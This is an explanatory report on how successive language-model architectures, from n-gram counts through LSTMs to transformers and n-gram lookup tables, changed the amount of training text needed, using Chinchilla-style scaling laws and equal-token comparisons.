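# Architectural changes and the historical data efficiency of language models

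## What does it mean for one architecture to need less text than another?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, based on the text so far. Its architecture is the structure of the calculation that produces those probabilities. The oldest statistical models counted how often short runs of words, called n-grams, occurred in a collection of text. Recurrent neural networks followed, most notably the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a text in order and carries a running summary forward. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. It relates each position in the text directly to the earlier ones. Nearly all large language models since then have been transformers, and many now contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights.

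Each architectural change improved predictions, but it is harder to find out how much each one reduced the text needed for training. Most published measures of progress are based on computation, which is a separate resource from text. An architecture can halve the computation needed for training and still need just as much text.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The web text in its experiments averaged about 1.4 tokens per word and 4.3 characters per token.

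Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this model would have a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. The two carry the same information, and loss is sometimes called "log-perplexity".

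Neither number means much without the text and the tokenizer behind it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses the log-perplexities that OpenAI recently published for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own source code. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) puts the values at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model used as the worked example below, has a loss near 1.94 on its own mix of web pages, books and news, by the formula its makers fitted, or a perplexity of about 7. These figures should not be used to rank the models, because code is much easier to predict than prose.

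Bits per byte allows comparison between models with different tokenizers, but the score still depends on the text. It is the loss per token divided by 0.693, which converts nats to bits, and then by the average number of bytes in a token. A loss of 1.94 at 4.3 bytes per token is therefore 0.65 bits per byte. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, reports that the model scores 0.667 bits per byte on general web pages and about half that, 0.337, on code from GitHub, where lower is better.

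Loss is also a narrow measure. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, calls it an excellent research tool, but he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it describes only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Pretraining is the right stage for studying how much text an architecture needs. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants AI developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure for that stage.

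### Parameters, compute and repeated text

A model's parameters are the weights set during training, and their number is usually written N. Counting methods vary slightly. Kaplan and his co-authors left out the embeddings, the table that converts tokens into numbers, while the Chinchilla paper included them. Mixture-of-experts models need two counts, which differ by much more. Total parameters are all the weights stored, and active parameters are those used to process any one token.

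Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. With D for the number of training tokens, the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to correct the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. This estimate leaves out the transformer computation that depends on passage length. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted more carefully, for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, their totals ranged from 1% below the estimate to 10% above it. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

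Those 1.4 trillion are processed tokens, which count a passage again each time training repeats it, whereas unique tokens count distinct text once. Chinchilla trained on its Wikipedia portion 3.4 times and its largest web collection 1.24 times, but covered only 13% of the available GitHub code. The published shares imply that roughly 1.27 trillion of the tokens were unique. The gap is small here but would be much larger for a model whose builders had run short of text. The distinction matters for the supply of text because an architecture that learns more from repeated text lowers the need for unique tokens without lowering the number processed.

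### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of parameters, tokens or compute. The most widely used one comes from the Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula's five constants to the final losses. They published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

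E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because natural text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by finite size, the amount by which even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters would fall short of the ideal. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, since the model has taken a limited number of learning steps on a limited sample of text and has seen each part of it only once. The formula has no term for repetition, so a repeated token counts the same as a new one.

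For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which together with E give a loss of 1.937. If the constants are right, limited text accounts for about two thirds of the loss that could in principle be removed, and limited model size accounts for the other third.

A compute budget can go toward a bigger model or more training tokens. The split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and the usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often make it smaller and train it on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

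### Data, parameter and compute efficiency

One architecture is more data-efficient than another if it reaches the same loss or test score with fewer training tokens. It is more compute-efficient if it reaches that loss or score with fewer operations, and more parameter-efficient if it needs fewer weights to reach the same loss on the same amount of text. The token saving is the factor or percentage by which switching architectures reduces the training tokens needed to reach the same loss.

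The literature on progress mostly uses another quantity, the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) defined it for improvements that developers add after training, such as better prompting. The gain is the estimated training compute a model would need to match its improved performance without the improvement, divided by the training compute it actually used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to training methods, including architectures, and made the gain a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C).

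Writing the gain as a function allows it to change with scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where mixture-of-experts might save a factor of only 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations but a factor of 4 at 10^25. A reported gain is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it was measured.

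### Three comparisons that can disagree

Researchers can test whether one architecture is better than another in three ways. They can train both on the same text with the same number of parameters. They can train both on the same text and let each builder choose the model's size. Or they can give both the same compute and let each builder choose how to divide it between model size and training tokens.

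A made-up architecture shows how the result of a comparison can depend on what is held equal. It runs every weight twice for each token, which makes a parameter as effective as 1.5 ordinary ones but doubles the computation it requires. It gets exactly as much from each token as a standard transformer. At 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's loss formula, with its printed constants, gives the made-up model a loss of 1.926 and Chinchilla 1.937. If the tokens stay fixed and both models grow without limit, they tie, because their parameter terms shrink towards zero and both losses approach 1.853. This is true in the formula, at least, though real models that are very large for their text begin to overfit, or memorise it. At equal compute, the made-up model does worse than Chinchilla. If it keeps all 1.4 trillion tokens, it can have only 35 billion parameters, and its loss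 is 1.945. No other split of the compute between parameters and tokens brings its loss below Chinchilla's.

Real architectures behave the same way. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared the standard transformer with the Universal Transformer, which reuses one set of weights at successive depths, and the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. The Universal Transformer was close to the best available in quality per parameter and the Switch Transformer fell short, but the order reversed for quality per operation. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that transformers with reused weights did slightly better than standard ones at equal parameter count and slightly worse at equal compute. Language model researchers often consider a comparison fair if the parameter counts match, but comparing how much text architectures need requires matching the number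 of tokens.

Both architectures must also train on the same text. Better-chosen text can lower the number of tokens needed without any change to the model, so comparing two systems from different years, each with its own data, mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model recipes and text collections from different years. They compared the results on test questions because they could not rank models trained on different data by loss on a fixed dataset. Only an equal-token comparison, in which both architectures train on the same number of tokens from the same text, isolates the effect of the architecture.

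Even then, a token saving is hard to measure. The direct method is to train the older architecture on several amounts of text and see how much it needs to match the newer one. Each amount needs its own run, because training normally lowers the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) on a schedule that ends with the run, and a model taken partway through a longer run has not had the full benefit. Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse results when the schedule was set for over 25% more tokens than were actually used. A token saving also applies only to a particular loss because, as Dehghani and colleagues warn, a method that reaches one level of quality in half the time may reach the next level later than its rival, or never.

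### Larger models need fewer tokens

Model size, as well as architecture, changes how much text a model needs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters and found that larger models took fewer tokens to reach the same loss. The smallest model able to reach a given loss needed almost 100 times as many tokens as a very large one.

The finding surprised many people at the time and led to the advice to spend most additional compute on model size. The Chinchilla paper later overturned that advice, but the finding itself still holds, and the two-term law explains it. The loss above E is the sum of a parameter term and a data term. A larger model has a smaller parameter term, so it can reach the same loss with a larger data term, which means less text. The table below applies the printed Chinchilla constants to a fixed target loss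 of 1.937. The figures were calculated for this report, and the outer rows are far outside the range of the experiments used to fit the formula.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 40 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 700 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Without limit | 0.32 trillion | Without limit |

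Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters cuts the tokens needed to reach this loss by a factor of 28. The next tenfold increase cuts them by a factor of only 2.4 and quadruples the compute. A model with fewer than about 2.9 billion parameters could not reach this loss on any amount of text, because its parameter term alone would be too large. The token count rises steeply as model size approaches that limit, so a factor as large as 100 depends a good deal on starting with a model near the minimum size.

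A newer system may therefore need fewer tokens than an older one only because it is bigger. In that case, the saving comes from using more compute, and a bigger model with the old architecture could have achieved it too.

### Why a gain in compute need not save any text

Suppose a new architecture makes each parameter as effective as k parameters in the old one and changes nothing else. Its loss then follows the old formula with kN in place of N. Suppose also that a developer wants to match, with the least compute, the loss of a compute-optimal model that uses the old architecture and has N₀ parameters trained on D₀ tokens.

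A new model with N parameters performs like an old one with kN parameters trained on the same tokens, and it takes 1/k as much compute to train. Compute falls by this factor for every combination of size and tokens that reaches the target. So if the old architecture needed the least compute with N₀ parameters and D₀ tokens, the new one needs the least with N₀/k parameters and D₀ tokens. With k = 2, the new model is half as large and takes half the compute, but it trains on the same number of tokens.

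Now suppose the new architecture makes each token worth m old ones and leaves the parameters unchanged. The same reasoning gives N₀ parameters and D₀/m tokens. With m = 2, training takes half the tokens and half the compute.

In both cases the compute-equivalent gain is 2. In general,

compute-equivalent gain = k × m

factor by which tokens fall = m

A reported gain of 2 could therefore mean saving half the text, none of it, or anything in between. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same accounting to estimate progress over time from published results. It defines effective parameters and effective data as the actual quantities multiplied by the gains from better methods. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Only the growth in effective data counts towards saving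 text in this sense.

This argument requires k to be the same at every model size, but it doesn't depend on the constants or the power-law form. If a new architecture raised the exponent α instead, its advantage would grow with model size, and the lowest-compute recipe would use a larger model and fewer tokens. With the printed constants, raising α from 0.34 to 0.40 would lower the compute-optimal number of tokens by about 22% for any target loss. So when the builder minimises compute, a gain in parameter efficiency can save some text only if the gain depends on model size.

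Someone who is short of text and has compute to spare can instead keep the model at its old size and train it on fewer tokens. The following calculation for Chinchilla again uses the published constants but does not appear in the Chinchilla paper. If each parameter becomes worth two and the model stays at 70 billion parameters, the parameter term is multiplied by 2^(−0.34), or 0.79, and falls from 0.083 to 0.066. This lowers the loss by 0.0175. The data term can then rise by the same amount, from 0.163 to 0.181, to return the loss to its old value. Because the data term shrinks slowly with text, at the power 0.28, this 10.7% rise corresponds to a cut in tokens of about 30%, from 1.4 trillion to 0.97 trillion.

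If parameter efficiency grows without limit, the parameter term vanishes, the data term can rise to 0.247, and the tokens needed fall to 0.32 trillion, a cut of about 77%. No improvement in parameter efficiency can save more than this at the same loss. The figure matches the last row of the table above because infinitely efficient parameters have the same effect as infinitely many ordinary ones. An architecture that needed 90% less text at this point would have to change the data term.

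The 30% token saving corresponds to a difference in loss of less than 0.02. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random starting point of training moved their losses by roughly 0.02, so it would be hard to distinguish the saving from chance with a single pair of runs at this scale.

### How firm the constants are

The percentages are only as accurate as the constants, which have been disputed since 2024. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The printed constants did not describe the data well, because they had been rounded and because the fitting program had stopped too early, as a Chinchilla co-author confirmed. The source file of the Chinchilla paper has β as 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at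 100 billion tokens. The new fit gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The printed fit implies about 70, which contradicts both that ratio and the Chinchilla paper's two other methods of estimation.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) offers another set of constants, with α and β both set to 0.353, fitted to models trained on C4, a public collection of web pages. Here is the Chinchilla example worked through with all four sets.

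| Constants | Parameter term | Data term | Token cut if each parameter is worth two | Largest possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.083 | 0.163 | 30.5% | 77% |
| The same, before rounding | 0.085 | 0.142 | 34.0% | 81% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.081 | 0.075 | 43.5% | 87% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, on C4 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 42.9% | 86% |

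The parameter term hardly changes, but the data term falls by half. When the data term is smaller, a given reduction in the parameter term can replace more text. The two later fits agree closely although they come from different collections of text. This is some reason to prefer 43% and 87% to the figures from the printed constants, though not a strong one, because the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report for B is more than half of B.

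The dispute matters less for choosing how to split a compute budget than for predicting losses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that its practical guidance held up. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) confirms that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but finds that its predictions get worse the further one extrapolates to larger compute.

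There is also some doubt about whether the two penalties should simply be added. Adding them assumes that the benefit of more text does not depend on the size of the model, whereas the 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues tied the two together. *Skaling* (2026) revives that coupling with Chinchilla-style exponents. On one large set of runs, its formula had less than half the error of the Chinchilla formula when predicting losses at token counts beyond those used for the fit. If parameters and text do interact in this way, the 30% and the 77% will shift again, by an amount that depends on how strong the coupling is. For a builder who minimises compute, doubling the worth of every parameter still saves no text, because that result does not depend on adding the penalties.

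## How much did neural networks gain over n-gram counts on the same text?

In 2010, adding a recurrent network to an n-gram model trained on up to a million words of newspaper text helped about as much as giving the n-gram model three to eight times as much text. The networks' perplexity advantage is larger on bigger collections, but the published n-gram results for those collections cover too few sizes to reliably estimate how many tokens the networks save. Most of these experiments use whole words as tokens.

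### Counting and the problem of zeros

An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it. To calculate a word's probability, it divides the number of times the word followed those words in the training text by the number of times those words occurred. If "strong" occurred ten times and was followed by "tea" twice, a model with n = 2 gives "tea" a probability of 0.2 after "strong".

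The model gives "soup" a probability of zero because "strong soup" never occurred. One such zero in the test text makes the perplexity infinite. The simplest remedy is back-off. If a sequence has no count, the model drops the earliest word of the context and uses the count for the shorter sequence. To keep the probabilities adding up to 1, it must also lower the probabilities of the words it has seen. Methods for doing this are called smoothing.

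Kneser-Ney smoothing (1995) subtracts a fixed amount from every count and shares out the freed probability according to how many different words each word has followed. Simpler methods share it according to how often each word occurs. With a subtraction of 0.75, the probabilities of "coffee", "wind" and "tea" after "strong" fall to 0.425, 0.225 and 0.125, which frees 0.225. Suppose the text contains 1,000 different word pairs, "soup" occurs 20 times, after 15 different words, and "Kong" occurs 50 times, always after "Hong". After "strong", "soup" then gets 0.225 × 15/1,000, or about 0.0034, and "Kong" gets 0.225 × 1/1,000, or about 0.0002. Sharing by frequency would have made "Kong" 2.5 times as likely as "soup". The three words already seen after "strong" also get a share of the 0.225. Longer n-gram models repeat the step at each context length.

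Chen and Goodman (1998) compared the main smoothing methods on different collections and amounts of text, and a modified form of Kneser-Ney smoothing became the usual baseline for later work. The choice of smoothing method alone can make a large difference on the same text. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reported that, on the benchmark's 0.83 billion words, a 5-gram model had a perplexity of 79.9 with Katz smoothing, an older back-off method, and 67.6 with Kneser-Ney.

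### Why more text does not fill the table

A vocabulary of V words allows V^n sequences of n words. The One Billion Word vocabulary has 793,471 entries, which allows about 3 × 10^29 five-word sequences, but the training text contains fewer than a billion of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are ordinary English that happens not to appear in the text.

Far larger collections have the same problem. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) checked test documents against 360 billion tokens of training text. At half or more of the positions, the longest run of preceding tokens found anywhere in the training text was six tokens or fewer.

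Builders of n-gram models have therefore usually stopped at n = 5. Longer n-grams bring little improvement. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) reports that Kneser-Ney perplexity on the One Billion Word text fell only from 67.6 at n = 5 to 62.9 at n = 8. With Katz smoothing, perplexity rose from 79.9 to 83.5 over the same range.

### Sharing evidence between similar words

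In an n-gram table, "cat" and "dog" are unrelated entries, so a thousand sentences about cats don't improve the prediction of a sentence about dogs. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) replaced the table with a network that gives each word a learned vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers in their experiments. The network calculates the probability of each possible next word from the vectors of the preceding words, and training adjusts the vectors and the network together.

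Words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors, and a small change in a vector changes the output only slightly. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" therefore raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room" and of sentences that mix words from the two. The number of parameters grows only linearly with V and n.

Bengio and his co-authors tested the idea on 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, a varied collection of English. The network reached a perplexity of 268 alone and 252 when averaged with a 3-gram model. The best n-gram model, which grouped words into 500 classes, reached 312. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, the averaged model reached 109 against 117 for a Kneser-Ney 5-gram, so its lead shrank from 19% to 7%. The lead may have shrunk because sharing matters less when there are more counts, or because the network needed more training. It made only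 five passes over the news text, which took three weeks on 40 processors, and it showed no signs of overfitting.

### Carrying context forward

Bengio's network still used a fixed window of at most five preceding words. A recurrent network instead calculates a new state, a list of numbers, after each word from that word and the previous state, so an early word can in principle affect any later prediction.

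In a simple recurrent network, the influence of an early word tends to fade. The state passes through the same weights and squashing function at every step, which multiplies that influence by some factor each time. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the influence remains after 100 words. The corrections made during training fade in the same way as they travel back through the steps, so the network has difficulty learning long-range connections.

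Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to deal with this. It has a second store, the cell, which it updates mostly by addition. In the form that later became standard, the update is

c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

h(t) = o × tanh(c(t))

Here c is the cell, h is the output passed to the next step, and g is new content. The network calculates g and the gates f, i and o from the current word and the previous output. The gates take values between 0 and 1, and each number in the cell has its own three gate values. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell remains, the input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell shows in the output. With a forget gate of 0.99, 37% of a stored value remains after 100 words, and training can push the gate closer to 1 where longer memory lowers the loss.

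### Results on equal text

Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, trained simple recurrent networks on up to 6.4 million words of newspaper text for a Wall Street Journal speech recognition task. With all 6.4 million words, the best single network had a perplexity of 171, compared with 221 for a Kneser-Ney 5-gram model. Mixing the two models reduced perplexity to 152.

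Three years later, Chelba and his co-authors released the One Billion Word Benchmark so that others could compare models on a larger fixed text. Their biggest recurrent network reached a perplexity of 51.3, against 67.6 for the 5-gram model. The network was paired with a component that used features for sequences of up to nine words, so the combined model was partly an n-gram model. A mixture of all their models reached 43.8. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) lowered the single-model figure from 51.3 to 30.0 with an LSTM that had a twentieth of the parameters. On the same text, perplexity fell more between the 2013 and 2016 networks than between the 5-gram model and the 2013 network.

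The benchmark's sentences are in random order, so remembering the previous sentence doesn't help a model. This removes part of a recurrent network's advantage over n-gram counts, which might be larger on continuous text. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) argue in *No News is Good News* that the benchmark's 2011 news has become a poor test of language modelling in general. This is a problem for models trained on newer text, but it matters less when comparing two models that were both trained on the benchmark's own news.

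| Training text | Words | n-gram model | Network alone | Network mixed with n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown corpus (Bengio and colleagues) | 0.8 million | 312 | 268 | 252 |
| Newspaper text (Mikolov and colleagues) | 6.4 million | 221 | 171 | 152 |
| Associated Press (Bengio and colleagues) | 14 million | 117 | – | 109 |
| One Billion Word (Chelba and colleagues) | 830 million | 67.6 | – | 51.3 |
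| One Billion Word (Jozefowicz and colleagues) | 830 million | 67.6 | 30.0 | – |

Perplexities are comparable only within a row or between the two One Billion Word rows.

On the Penn Treebank, which has about 930,000 training words from the Wall Street Journal, the gain over n-gram counts depended heavily on the training method. A Kneser-Ney 5-gram model has a perplexity of about 141, and a simple recurrent network reached about 125 in 2011. In 2014, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues reported about 115 for a small LSTM and 78 for a large one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to make memorising the text harder. A large network without dropout would have overfitted so few words, so the LSTM's gates alone don't explain the drop to 78.

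### From perplexity to text saved

Mikolov and his co-authors published results for the 5-gram model at three sizes of text, which allows an estimate of the token saving. The last column below, which is not in their paper, comes from drawing straight lines through these results on logarithmic scales and finding where they reach the perplexity of the mixture.

| Training words | 5-gram model | 5-gram model and network | Words the 5-gram model needs to match the mixture |
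|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 336 | 271 | 1.5 million (7.5 times as many) |
| 1 million | 287 | 225 | 5.6 million (5.6 times) |
| 6.4 million | 221 | 156 | about 76 million (12 times), extrapolated |

The factor of 12 is extrapolated beyond the curve's last measured point, so it is much less certain than the other two. All three rows describe a network added to an n-gram model. For the best network alone at 6.4 million words, the same extrapolation gives a factor of about 6.

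Mikolov and colleagues also measured the percentage of words a speech recogniser got wrong with each model, which lets us check that last figure without extrapolating. Three of their larger networks, trained alone on 6.4 million words, had error rates between 12.0% and 12.5%. A 5-gram model trained on 37 million words, nearly six times as many, had 12.2%. But judging by word error rates at the two smaller sizes, adding the network was worth only about 3.5 times the text, roughly half of what perplexity suggests. Perplexity may exaggerate the saving here, or the recogniser may have had little room to benefit from a better language model.

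The paper claims a much larger gain on a second task, transcribing meetings. Networks trained on 5.4 million words had an error rate of 24.2%, about the same as the 24.5% and 24.1% of n-gram models built from more than 1.3 billion words. The n-gram models used about 240 times as much text, but this is not a token saving in the sense used here, because the 5.4 million words were transcripts of meetings and telephone conversations, much closer to the test than the larger collection was. A 5-gram model trained on the same 5.4 million words had an error rate of 25.7%, so most of the apparent saving came from the choice of text.

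Nothing comparable is available for the One Billion Word text. If its 5-gram model improved as steeply with more text as the newspaper one did between 1 and 6.4 million words, it would need about 7 times the text to reach a perplexity of 51.3 and about 300 times to reach 30.0. The second estimate is not reliable, because a 5-gram model uses only four words of context, which limits how low its perplexity can go with any amount of text. If 30.0 is below that limit, as it may well be, the token saving has no finite value.

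### More passes and more computation

Mikolov's networks usually made 10 to 20 passes over their training text, and Chelba's made 10. An n-gram model gains practically nothing from a second pass, because counting a text twice doubles every count and leaves the proportions unchanged. With a million unique words, Mikolov's network would have processed 10 to 20 million, while a 5-gram model could have matched the mixture with one pass over 5.6 million. The network therefore needed more processed tokens than the 5-gram model, and the saving is only in unique tokens.

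The neural networks also needed much more computation. Chelba's biggest network trained for 240 hours on 24 processors, while the Kneser-Ney model took 3 hours on 100. The network therefore used about 19 times as many processor-hours, although Chelba and his co-authors warn that the times depend partly on the software. Mikolov's team stopped at 6.4 million words because their most complex networks already took several weeks to train.

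N-gram models could have used that computation to catch up to some extent. Joshua Goodman's 2001 study *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* combined all the known refinements and cut perplexity by 38% to 50%, depending on the amount of text, compared with a 3-gram model using Katz smoothing. The 5-gram baselines above include only some of those refinements, so comparing against them somewhat overstates the networks' gain. Two of the most useful refinements were grouping similar words into classes and keeping a cache of recent words, and a network learns to do something like both.

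### Trillions of tokens and no network

In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google (2007) counted n-grams in up to two trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla trained on 15 years later. Translations kept improving as the text grew. At that scale they used Stupid Backoff, a rule that takes little compute and multiplies the score by a fixed factor each time it shortens the context. The scores don't add up to 1, so they are not probabilities and have no perplexity, which means the experiment can't be placed on the same curve as a neural network. When Chelba and colleagues rescaled such scores on the One Billion Word text, they got a perplexity of 87.9, much worse than Kneser-Ney on the same words.

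Liu and his co-authors removed the limit on n. For each prediction, their system finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the indexed text and counts which tokens followed it. The full index covers five trillion tokens, but the test used one of 360 billion. The method gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, against 29% for a 5-gram model. The rate exceeded 75% when at least 15 preceding tokens matched. The method was good at finishing long words, set phrases and names, but poor at predicting the first token of a name, which usually requires knowing what the passage is about.

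Liu and colleagues did not calculate a perplexity for unlimited n-grams alone, because the method still gives many tokens a probability of zero. They combined it with neural models instead, which cut perplexity by up to 73% and helped even a model with 70 billion parameters. Some of those models had been trained on other collections, so part of the gain may come from text they had not seen. Either way, a plain search found a good deal that the trained networks had not learned.

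### N-gram tables inside transformers

In October 2026, Herman Brunborg used this gap to cut the NanoGPT Speedrun record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). Entrants in the Speedrun compete to train a model to roughly the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. While the graphics processors train Brunborg's network, the machine's ordinary processors, previously almost idle, build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in a 37-billion-token collection. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

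This saves time but does not reduce the amount of text the whole system needs, because the table covers more text than the network trains on. Brunborg's test data includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur one to five times in the table's collection and probably never in the network's own training text. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, and the record model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the overall gain comes from more common phrases, but the counts for those also come from the larger collection.

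In January 2026, researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced Engram, which gives a transformer a table of learned vectors indexed by the last few tokens (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). A hash function turns each sequence of tokens into a row number, which keeps the table to a manageable size but means that different sequences sometimes share a row. Engram uses several tables with different hash functions to reduce the damage from these collisions. A gate then compares the retrieved vector with the network's current state and shrinks the vector's contribution when the two don't fit. Training adjusts the vectors along with the rest of the network, using no additional text.

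DeepSeek has since used the method in a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes tables with 196 billion parameters, indexed by sequences of two, three and four tokens. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that a Qwen model from Alibaba also uses Engram.

The January experiments compared models trained on the same number of tokens. Cheng and his co-authors started with a mixture-of-experts transformer of about 10 billion parameters and moved roughly a fifth of its inactive parameters from the experts to an Engram table. Total parameters, active parameters and compute stayed the same, which implies about 100 billion training tokens in both cases. The loss fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109. According to the data term of the Chinchilla formula, that is equivalent to needing 13% to 18% fewer tokens, depending on which published constants one uses. The estimate is rough, because those constants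 come from other text and from transformers without experts. The difference in loss is also smaller than the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to random starting points. However, Cheng and colleagues tried a range of splits between experts and table at two compute budgets and found the best one in nearly the same place both times, so the difference is less likely to be chance than a single pair of runs would suggest.

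## How do transformers and LSTMs compare on equal tokens?

When trained on the same books, a transformer with about 110 million parameters needs roughly half as many tokens as a simplified LSTM of similar size to reach a given perplexity. Some published estimates of the transformer's advantage are much larger, up to several hundredfold, but they measure compute rather than tokens and rely mainly on extrapolating from very small models. On the smallest text collections, LSTMs had the best results until about 2019.

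### Looking back instead of carrying forward

An LSTM stores what it retains from a text in a fixed-size state. Its gates determine what to keep as each word arrives, before the model has processed any later words that might depend on it. A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token and uses self-attention to draw on those records each time it makes a prediction.

At each position, the network holds a vector for the current token. It multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query at position t with the key at each position j up to t:

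score(t, j) = q(t) · k(j) / √d

The dimension of the vectors is d, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with d. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average of the values, so most of its information comes from the positions whose keys best match the query.

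A transformer layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices, then passes the result at each position through a small feed-forward network. The comparisons don't depend on word order, so the network also needs some encoding of position.

In a transformer, a name from 500 tokens ago can affect the next prediction in a single step, whereas in an LSTM it has to be preserved through 500 updates of the state. A 12-layer LSTM with 768 units per layer carries forward 18,432 numbers, counting cells and outputs, however long the text is. A transformer of the same depth and width stores 18,432 numbers for every token, counting keys and values, which comes to 9.4 million after 512 tokens. But the number of comparisons the transformer makes grows with the square of the text's length.

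The designs of transformers and LSTMs don't settle which needs less text. A transformer's direct access to earlier words should make long-range patterns easier to learn. But *Language Modeling using LMUs* (Chilkuri et al., 2021) points out that transformers have little built-in structure and depend on large amounts of data to make up for it. An LSTM has more built-in structure, since it reads in order and applies the same update at every word.

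### The small collections, 2017 to 2019

In 2017, researchers still tested most new language models on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. According to *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers* (2016), WikiText-2 has 2.1 million training words, a little over twice as many as the Penn Treebank.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that recent gains on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 came from better tuning rather than better architectures. They used the same automatic tuner on three kinds of recurrent network: the LSTM; the recurrent highway network, which updates its state several times per word; and a cell that a program had designed by trial and error. With 24 million parameters on the Penn Treebank, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3, the designed cell 59.7 and the highway network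 62.2. The LSTM also had the lowest perplexity on WikiText-2, at 65.9. In 2014, an LSTM of the same size had reached 78.4 on the Penn Treebank, so three years of better training methods had cut its perplexity by a quarter on the same text.

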